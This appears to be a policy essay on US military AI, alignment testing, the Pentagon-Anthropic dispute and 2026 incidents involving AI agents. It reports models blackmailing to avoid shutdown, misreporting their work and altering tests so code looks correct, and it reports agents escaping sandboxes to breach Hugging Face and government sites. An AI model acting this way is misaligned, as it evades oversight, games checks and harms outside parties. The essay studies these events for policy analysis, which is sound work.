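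When a model behaves better in tests it recognises, the effect on its score can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of cases when it recognises a test and in 5% when it does not. If it recognises 10% of tests, the measured rate is about 4.6%. If it recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 1.4%, even though its behaviour in the field has not changed. An official comparing the two scores would wrongly conclude that the developer had removed most of the problem.

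Some of the other evidence in *Off Target* comes from contrived situations. In a June 2025 Anthropic experiment, leading models with access to an executive's emails at a fictional company often blackmailed him to avoid being shut down. CNAS accepts that real deployments rarely offer such a perfect opportunity, and that misbehaviour has so far been worse in experiments than in use. But OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations typical of real use and found that it sometimes invented facts or claimed to have done things it had not, while its written reasoning showed otherwise. Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered tests so that its code appeared to work, even when told not to.

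Those models are now more than a year old, and their rates are weak evidence about the models the Pentagon is installing today. The trend has also not moved steadily in one direction. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed their tasks more than earlier models did, but later releases from both companies were more capable and misbehaved less. The incidents of 2026, when agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, are reason enough not to assume that developers have since solved the problem.

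The government can make testing less effective by setting careless purchasing rules. Monitors can sometimes find passages in a model's written reasoning that show it is about to deceive the user. If the government rejected every model whose reasoning contained such passages, developers would have an incentive to train the passages away, which may remove the evidence of deception without stopping it.

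### War and authorised deception

CNAS thinks misalignment is more likely to appear in war than in civilian use, because war constantly produces situations that nobody foresaw in training, and the enemy will create more of them on purpose. The argument is strong, since the coin experiment shows how a harmless-looking objective goes wrong once conditions change. More speculatively, CNAS notes that stories about machines that turn on their makers are common in training data, and suggests that a model in a military role might be more inclined to act them out. There is some evidence that such stories affect behaviour, but CNAS acknowledges that hardly anyone has studied whether military settings make misalignment worse.

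Military work also conflicts with the usual aims of alignment training. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A military model must withhold information from people without clearance, deceive an enemy and help commanders use force. When planning a feint, for example, it might write false radio messages for the enemy to overhear, but it must still tell its own commander truthfully where the troops are.

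Human officers know whom they may deceive and on whose authority. Developers have begun to train models on written specifications that rank the people who may give instructions and limit what each may ask for. In a war the enemy would try to impersonate those people, so a model that deceives only on proper authority needs a reliable way to tell whether an instruction really comes from them.

Training a model to deceive in one setting might make it deceptive in others. Experiments give some reason for worry, because models that learned to cheat on their tasks went on to sabotage and deceive elsewhere. Telling the models during training that the cheating was acceptable largely prevented this. Clear permission might also keep military deception from spreading to other settings, though cheating on a task is very different from misleading an enemy army.

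### The Pentagon's argument for speed

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy with a very different emphasis. In it, the Department of War (2026) argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, and expects the side that learns faster to win. It therefore wants small teams to give soldiers AI, collect their reactions within days and release improvements before the enemy can adapt.

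The strategy requires the newest models to be available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and makes the ability to do this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Officials will report monthly on how quickly they deploy AI. A "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute, and the barriers it is meant to remove include testing and certification. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said such barriers were "now treated as operational risks".

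The sentence about imperfect alignment is less radical than it sounds, because no model is perfectly aligned and an army that insisted on perfection would have no AI. CNAS quotes the sentence without rejecting it and calls the administration's urgency appropriate. The strategy does not define "alignment". In the Pentagon's AI glossary, the word refers to human preferences and values, and Hegseth may have had political bias partly in mind, since he also bans models with "ideological 'tuning'". But an officer who reads the sentence as an instruction will conclude that speed comes first.

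Whether speed should come first depends on the system. Suppose testing takes four weeks and lowers the chance of a serious failure by ten percentage points, and each week of delay loses 1 unit of military value, or 4 in total. For a model that drafts supply reports, a serious failure might lose 10 units, so testing would save only 1 on average and the Pentagon should use the model at once. For a model that picks targets, a failure might lose 1,000 units, so testing would save 100 on average and the Pentagon should wait. If the country were losing a war and each week without the targeting model meant a loss of 50 units, the delay would lose 200 and using the model untested would be the better choice.

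Hegseth is right, then, about systems whose failures do little harm and can be reversed, and in emergencies he may be right about others. But he also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which means treating delay in peacetime as if it were as harmful as delay in wartime. One of his seven priority projects would use AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the strategy applies the same preference for speed to office software and to the use of lethal force. The researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West have objected that this kind of reasoning lowers the safety standard military systems must meet.

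The strategy's other premise is that quick use reveals faults quickly, which is often true. In 1941 American submarines went to war with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that the Navy had hardly tested with live warheads. Crews soon reported that it ran too deep and often failed to explode, but the Navy took until late 1943 to correct all the faults, partly because its ordnance experts blamed the crews. A torpedo that fails to explode is also much easier to notice than a model that slants its intelligence summaries or behaves well until it has access to something important.

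The 30-day rule also makes testing harder. AI developers can't correct a finished model line by line, as engineers did with the Patriot's software. They train a new model, which the Pentagon then has to evaluate from scratch. With a new model every few months and 30 days to install it, testers would have to do their most difficult work on the companies' release schedules.

### The dispute with Anthropic

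The Pentagon soon had to decide how far it trusted one supplier, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two bans.

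The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth answered that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and that none of them would hold a veto over the Pentagon.

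The Pentagon denied wanting either use that Anthropic banned. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in remarks quoted by WFMD that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore more about who would decide on future operations than about any planned one. Because a contract can outlast an official's assurance, Anthropic still had reason to want the ban in writing.

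On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

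Amodei refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws. The next morning his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, who had been leading the negotiations, sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

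Michael had also written the four-page risk assessment that justified the designation. In it, he warned that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which could hide biases or backdoors and which Anthropic might disable during a battle. He also said that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. If so, he had a serious practical objection, because the military might have to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy.

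### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and won one case and lost the other.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

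Judge Lin ruled that the first law did not cover a company that argued openly about contract terms, because Congress had written it to stop covert sabotage. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing. The government's technical case had also failed. After Anthropic showed that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, government lawyers argued instead that it might supply a poisoned new version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

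The majority in Washington applied a broader law. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, the judges accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touches the model afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. They thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal in battle could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, believed this law also required malicious intent.

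Both pieces of evidence look weaker in the California record. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped resolve the problem. The remark about an operation came from an unnamed executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. But the majority only had to decide whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and any recorded refusal makes it easier to find that it was.

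The second designation remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision as of late November.

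In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was about to finish removing Claude from classified work. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. By the court's account, however, Anthropic had offered to drop everything but its two bans. The Freedom Bunker article also says that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had failed. Other agencies have meanwhile worked with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws.

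The dispute gives CNAS's argument some support, because the Pentagon gave up a system for lack of trust even though Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities." But officials distrusted the company. Claude had not acted against its operators in the field, and better alignment research would not have settled who controls the terms of a contract.

### Whose intentions a military model should follow

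Defining alignment by what developers and operators intend works only when they intend the same thing. In a military system, a soldier, a general, the president, Congress and the company that developed the model may all want different things from it.

The chain of command has a good democratic case behind it, because voters chose the president and can remove him, while nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the practical case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A general who plans an operation around a model needs to know beforehand that it will work.

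Anthropic's bans on autonomous weapons and surveillance should be judged separately. The weapons ban was mainly a claim about its product's limits, like an aircraft maker's warning not to fly above a certain height. The developer knows the model's weaknesses best, and the Pentagon would be foolish to ignore its warning. The surveillance ban rested partly on a judgement that American law is out of date. That may be true, but a company has no special authority to decide it, and the proper remedy is for Congress to change the law.

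"Any lawful use" has its own weakness, because the government's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful. When they are wrong, the last safeguard has been soldiers' duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. A model that obeys every order removes that safeguard from any task it takes over. But a model that judges legality for itself could be mistaken, or an enemy could talk it into refusing a legitimate order. CNAS lists inappropriate whistleblowing as a possible form of misalignment.

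In a workable compromise, the chain of command would set the objectives, the developer would disclose before the sale what the model will not or cannot reliably do, and the model would have to stop and consult a human in a short list of agreed cases. Commanders can plan around a known limit, but an unannounced refusal during an operation is a failure, whatever the reason. Anthropic did fairly well by this standard because it stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

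The Pentagon has accepted similar limits from OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. OpenAI's contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". If he is wrong, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had called a threat to national security when Anthropic asked for it. The two companies' contracts may differ in who decides whether a use breaks the rules, which would matter more in an emergency than how the rules are worded.

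### Buying, testing and research

CNAS wants the government to treat alignment as a separate problem when buying, testing and using AI, and to stop relying on developers' own assurances. Agencies with sensitive uses should buy from at least two independent developers, so that a fault in one company's models would not affect every system and agencies could use one model to check another. Removing Claude left the Pentagon with one fewer developer, though it still had several others.

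The government should also fund ways to verify how a developer trained its model. Cryptographic methods can already support some claims about training data without revealing the data, but they don't yet cover most of what a buyer would want to know. Such verification would address Michael's fear of a poisoned update better than banning one company did, because the government itself admits that the same fear applies to every supplier.

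CNAS recommends supporting independent evaluators and testing models on realistic copies of military networks, which would make the tests harder for a model to recognise. It also proposes exercises that assume the model is misaligned. A team of experts would play the model, with the same access to email and code, and try to do harm without being caught. The Pentagon could run these exercises without giving up its strategy. If it is going to use imperfectly aligned systems, it should at least find out whether its other safeguards would contain one.

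All this needs people who understand alignment research, and most of them work for AI companies. CNAS proposes giving some of them security clearances in advance, so that the government could call on them in a crisis, and adding alignment to CAISI's work. It also wants DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the intelligence agencies' research arm to fund basic alignment research, but doesn't say how much they should spend. Companies have a commercial reason to make their models dependable, but they find it hard to move scarce staff and computing power away from the next release. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the paper, so the paper's call for more such research is not surprising.

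Congress has already provided some of the legal basis in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare policy for advanced AI. Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them, including commercial models for classified systems.

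Hegseth's strategy makes these provisions more important. His Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute, so it cannot cancel the duty to create the framework. It might still be able to exempt a particular project from the framework's tests if Congress did not write those tests into the law. A standard assessment also does not necessarily cover alignment. CNAS asks the officials who carry out the three sections to include it, using tests that a model can't easily recognise as tests.

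## AI systems as a source of security threats

When commanders can't rely on an AI system, their country loses an advantage. Some critics of the dominance policy make the more serious claim that a country's own frontier models can endanger it, even while it leads the world in building them. People can misuse a model, or the model can do damage without being instructed to.

Leading the world in AI does not protect a country from people who misuse AI models or from models that take harmful actions without being instructed to. Misuse requires a hostile person with access to the model, so a developer can reduce it by checking who its customers are and by training the model to refuse certain requests. Neither precaution helps much against uninstructed actions, which can happen inside the developer's laboratory before any customer has access to the model.

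### Hacking

Foreign attackers have already used an American model in cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty companies and government agencies, and that the model had carried out most of the operation with little human help. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work. But the group had access to Claude as a customer, so it did not need to steal the model's weights or wait for a Chinese company to build a comparable model.

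Models have become much better at hacking since then. In April 2026, the British institute AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it later used to test Chinese models. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished it in two of ten attempts. Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

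That calculation is too favorable to the attacker, because in a real network a failed attempt may alert the defenders. AISI's network had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests are therefore good evidence about poorly defended networks but weak evidence about a bank with a security team on watch. Poorly defended networks are common, though, and some belong to hospitals and water companies.

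Anthropic thought the danger serious enough to keep Mythos Preview from the public. According to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), the company called it "far ahead" of other models in cybersecurity and gave access only to approved organisations. In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which no OpenAI model had reached before. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version reserved it for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

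OpenAI made this classification itself, and a developer gains some prestige from a model that sounds powerful. But the classification is unlikely to be mere advertising, because it also brought the company restrictions that a lower one would not have. The version of Astra that OpenAI sells to the public refuses advanced hacking requests, so the public's protection depends partly on how reliably the model keeps to its developer's limits when a user tries to talk it out of them, which is a question of alignment.

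### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is weaker. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Everyone attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group could use the AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

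The trial counts against the claim that a chatbot could already turn an amateur into a virologist in 2025, but it does not show that the models gave no help. So few people finished that the result is compatible with the AI group doing anywhere from about nine percentage points worse to six points better, which would nearly double an amateur's chances. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The trial can't settle whether a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills, would gain more from good advice than a novice or need it less. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial of 2026 models.

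For now, the argument about misuse is well supported by evidence on hacking but mostly precautionary in biology. Precaution can still be reasonable, since a pandemic could kill millions of people and some safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, take no time from AI developers.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. (An agent is a model set up to act through software over many steps.) The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said the attack had come from its own agents.

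OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, then searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated independently. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, and that 688 agents took part in the attack, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*.

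Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task, but nearly all of them joined in anyway. OpenAI traced part of the problem to training, which had rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. The test also contributed, because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking for days because they made a false assumption about how OpenAI scored the test.

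The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took complete control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Then they broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. One of his engineers told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

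This did little damage to national security. The absence of malice is still a concern, because governments usually protect themselves from hostile states partly by threatening retaliation, and that threat can't deter an agent that is only trying to pass a test.

### Government websites

OpenAI then reviewed its agents' earlier activity and found that one had broken into an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the episode from documents the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had assigned medical spending research to an internal agent that lacked the usual public safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

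OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the event, when it emailed an address for public tip-offs. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline. Neither OpenAI nor the agency found evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* described the target as Australia's "national healthcare database", which makes the breach sound worse than it was.

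The delay is more troubling than the data involved. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he called the break-in "not super-sophisticated" but agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Australia is an American ally and received an explanation. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American operation and would have had little reason to believe a denial.

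On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used American government websites in unexpected ways. They took public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and from the Census Bureau, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). DT Next's *OpenAI’s Systems Meddled With US Government Sites After Going Rogue* reported that, in the Census Bureau's case, an agent used login details it had found online. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had reached non-public SEC data, and the Commerce Department told reporters that the census data was public, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

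Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack of the Education Department's civil rights website. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice Department and at websites in five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

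OpenAI could stop these agents when it knew what they were doing, but it often found out weeks or months later. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-chair of the AI caucus in Congress, told CNN that the episode was "another example of a loss of human control". Strictly speaking, it was a failure of oversight, which would become a loss of control if the agents could do something irreversible before OpenAI found out.

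By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and Anthropic, Google and Meta had also disclosed incidents. The TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 incidents that the four companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Its author, who co-founded the security company Mitiga and has a business interest in the subject, thinks the real number is above 80. In one of his examples, which involved no hacking, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company took 72 days to notice.

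### AI as the target and AI as the source

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, gave such events an official name, "control incident". They defined it as an event in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those limits to define the agent's task or to keep it under human oversight. The definition appears in the National Law Review, along with a second category, the near-miss, for events that could foreseeably have become incidents.

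An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any hostile outsider directed the agent to take it. Suppose an agent that handles a ministry's email sends a confidential file to a stranger. If an attacker had hidden an instruction in an incoming message, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and the AI system would be the target of an attack. If the agent sent the file because the stranger could help it finish its work, the AI system would be the source of the harm. With no attacker to find, the ministry would have to look for the fault in the agent's training or in the access it was given.

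American law already defined a cybersecurity incident as one in which a system or its information is the target. The same event can also be a control incident, as at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were the source and another company's servers were the target. The agencies also list control incidents outside computing, such as an agent moving machinery or money without authority. Their example of unauthorised messages to outsiders seems to cover the Philadelphia tip.

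Officials had been moving towards this distinction for some months. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of NIST slides from May, listed victim or target as only one of the roles AI can play in an incident. TechTarget's *News brief* reported that CISA, the NSA and agencies from four allied countries had also included "behavioral misalignment" among the dangers of AI agents.

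The definition matters because people who want to separate security from safety usually classify loss of control as a safety issue. They can then support guarding model weights and catching hackers while leaving misbehaving models to researchers. That division is harder to maintain now that the NSA and CISA, which protect networks, treat an agent departing from its instructions as a security problem even when nobody is attacking. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented the document as progress on a recommendation in Trump's AI Action Plan, so the idea did not come from the administration's opponents.

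However, the agencies did not say that control incidents threaten the nation or that the country should slow down. Their guidance is voluntary, and CISA said it was meant for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, according to The Vanguard USA. The definition also leaves out some of what worries critics. For example, a model that subtly slants its intelligence summaries may be badly misaligned without breaking any limit its operator has set.

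It may also exclude some of the incidents that critics cite. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with a contractor left machines in Anthropic's tests connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model that attacks a real company because it was told to attack a simulated one has arguably followed its instructions, so it would be a mistake to count all 30 disclosures as evidence of misalignment.

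### Whether ordinary security would have been enough

Sceptics can reply that these were failures of testing and training, which competent security would have stopped, and much of the record supports them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet. Axios reported that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. The company says the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that running models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

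Both findings come from OpenAI, after the incident. The company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so success on the same incident is not a fair test. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave many failures at OpenAI's scale, since its review covered billions of agent runs. If one run in 100,000 went wrong, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 failures in every billion runs.

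The missing precautions also probably went beyond ordinary security. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. The monitoring that OpenAI says would have caught them comes from AI safety research. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* makes the general point that a technically secure system can still do harm through its own unintended actions.

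The trouble also occurred outside hacking tests. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was doing research on health spending. OpenAI also found agents cheating on tests that involved a protein database and a spreadsheet, according to Newsbeast. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities and motives of AI agents, told reporters that this suggested the problem had deeper causes.

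The sceptics are right that the incidents don't prove today's agents are uncontrollable. But if better monitoring would have prevented the worst of them, a leading company failed to take a fairly easy precaution. That would support the charge of neglect and weaken the claim that safety must slow AI development a great deal.

### Whether the same models strengthen defence

A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner, who may then fix them. This was one reason vetted organisations were given access to Mythos before the public. Gold reported that OpenAI was offering its most advanced models to vetted parts of government so that they could get ahead of attackers. If defenders act quickly enough, a more capable model could make the country safer from hackers.

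Whether such models help defenders more than attackers depends largely on who gets them first and how fast they act. A large software company can fix a flaw within days, but a hospital may take months to install the fix, and by then criminals may have an open model of similar ability. The benefits for defence are therefore a good reason to develop such models, but not to release them to everyone at once. Making other customers wait is a safety measure because it gives defenders time to fix flaws.

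Defence is also slower in biology. A model might help to design a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions.

The agents that guard a network need wide access to do their work, and they can themselves misbehave without being instructed to. The three agencies evidently had this in mind when they advised testing safeguards with AI attackers only where "out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems", as quoted in The Vanguard USA. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials belonging to the tool that monitored the company's own security.

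### Whether a rival's models would pose the same threat

American restraint cannot prevent dangerous models from becoming available. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities its agents showed in July soon. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that other people might deliberately do what his company's agents had done by accident. If Chinese open models are four to eight months behind American ones, an attacker turned away by an American company can wait that long and download a comparable model.

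For misuse, this objection is largely correct, and lasting protection would require better defences and probably an agreement that covers China's developers as well.

The objection is much weaker when agents act without instructions. When an American company's agents escape, the cause is that company's training and supervision, and it can correct both without waiting for China to act. Chinese agents may escape too, and Newsbeast mentions a similar incident with a model from Moonshot, but their failures would add to the American ones. Suppose each country's agents cause ten serious incidents a year. If American precautions prevent nine of the American incidents, the total falls from 20 to 11, even if China changes nothing.

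Some of that gain would disappear if the precautions slowed American companies so much that customers switched to less careful Chinese ones. A months-long halt might do that. Monitoring every test and stopping any that sets off an alarm would hardly change who leads, and in July 2026 the companies that would have benefited first were both American.

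## What the record of US policy shows

A company that ignores an alarm has been careless, but it does not follow that its government has been careless too. Critics who accuse the government of neglecting AI safety need a standard for what it should have done. Five questions cover most of what people on either side expect of it:

1. Do officials have enough money and staff to examine frontier models?
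2. Can they report an unwelcome finding without fearing for their jobs?
3. Can anyone make a company submit to a test or act on the result?
4. Does the public learn what the testers found?
5. Does the government change its approach after a known failure?

A good answer to one question can partly make up for a bad answer to another. Secret results would matter less if an independent body could see them, and voluntary tests would be enough if every company took part and fixed the faults testers found. The answers also depend on what US policy is compared with. Britain is a fair comparison for funding, since its testing institute, AISI, does much the same job as its US counterpart. For rules, the Biden administration is the natural comparison, since it also relied mainly on voluntary promises.

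### The testing centre's budget

The government's main testing centre for frontier models began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's officials set up inside NIST. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

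CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, which brings CAISI's 2026 total to about $15 million, and puts British funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply an AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff, although most companies that build frontier models are American. CAISI has less money to test all companies' models, including Chinese ones, than the $25 million Scott Alexander allowed for testing at a single company when he estimated the cost of safety rules.

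The results probably reflect this difference. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, since the companies decide what the reports include.

CAISI does have strengths. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that its technical staff have a reputation as some of the best in Washington. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it models with few or no guardrails, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done in 2024, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. This lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI will help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI.

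CAISI is short of money by British standards, but the shortage predates the dominance policy, and Trump's administration has maintained it. Congress sets the budget, and it provided no more than $10 million in 2024, when Biden was president. A draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million. In June 2026, House members tried to bring a smaller bill closer to that figure, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million.

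### Who the testers answer to

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who already runs NIST, has been acting director since then, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

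In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. Two former officials later told the Associated Press (AP) that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The critics the AP interviewed feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the technology industry.

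CAISI has never been legally independent, although the Associated Press describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department. It is an office within NIST, and no statute sets out its duties. Biden could have dismissed its director as easily as the White House did in 2026.

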